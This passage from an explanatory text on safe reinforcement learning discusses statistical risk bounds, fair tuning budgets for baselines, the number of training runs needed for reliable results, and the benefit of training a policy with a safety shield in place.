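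The true risk was much lower than these bounds. Direct tests of 1,000 episodes gave a bound of about 2.5% over the same range of α. The bound was 2.5% even at α = 1, where the new policy is identical to the old one, so the increase from 0.9% comes from testing fewer episodes.

A policy trained under a limit of α = 100 still had a measured bound of 2.5% and reached the goal about 14% faster than the old one. A policy trained without regard to the hazard was 19% faster under the same limit, but violated the rule far more often. Once a policy exists and testing is safe, direct tests are therefore much more informative than the formula, but the formula also covers training, before there is a final policy to test.

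### Making a comparison fair

A comparison between penalties and synthesis should give both similar tuning budgets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats tuning as part of the method and says every algorithm needs a comparable chance to do well, with settings chosen for both reward and safety. It also warns that beating plain PPO on violations proves little, because PPO does not account for the constraint. Stronger baselines include methods with a multiplier, a barrier-function shield and a simple rule-based controller.

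A setting unrelated to safety can reverse the ranking of methods. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered this limit from 0.3 to 0.1 in one task, the returns of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had been beating them. *SB-TRPO* ran its competitors with their published default settings and a cost limit of zero, but tuned its own new setting. Its competitors might have done better with similar tuning.

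The number of training runs also affects how precise the result is. Across the easiest versions of their tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% above and below the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two tasks, three runs happened to give such similar results that the average looked more certain than it did after 20 runs.

The comparison should also state which method had a model of the dynamics. Yun and colleagues gave their safeguard the exact dynamics, while the penalty learners had only rewards and were tested with only two penalty sizes. The results show what a safeguard can do with the exact dynamics, but not that a penalty would do worse with the same information. For example, a designer could use the dynamics to penalize irrecoverable states, or add the same safeguard to a policy trained without it.

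When Yun and colleagues added the safeguard to the quadrotor policy only after training, every test episode was safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse than when the policy had trained with the safeguard. Both versions used the same model at test time, so this comparison is better evidence for training with a safeguard than the comparison with penalties alone.
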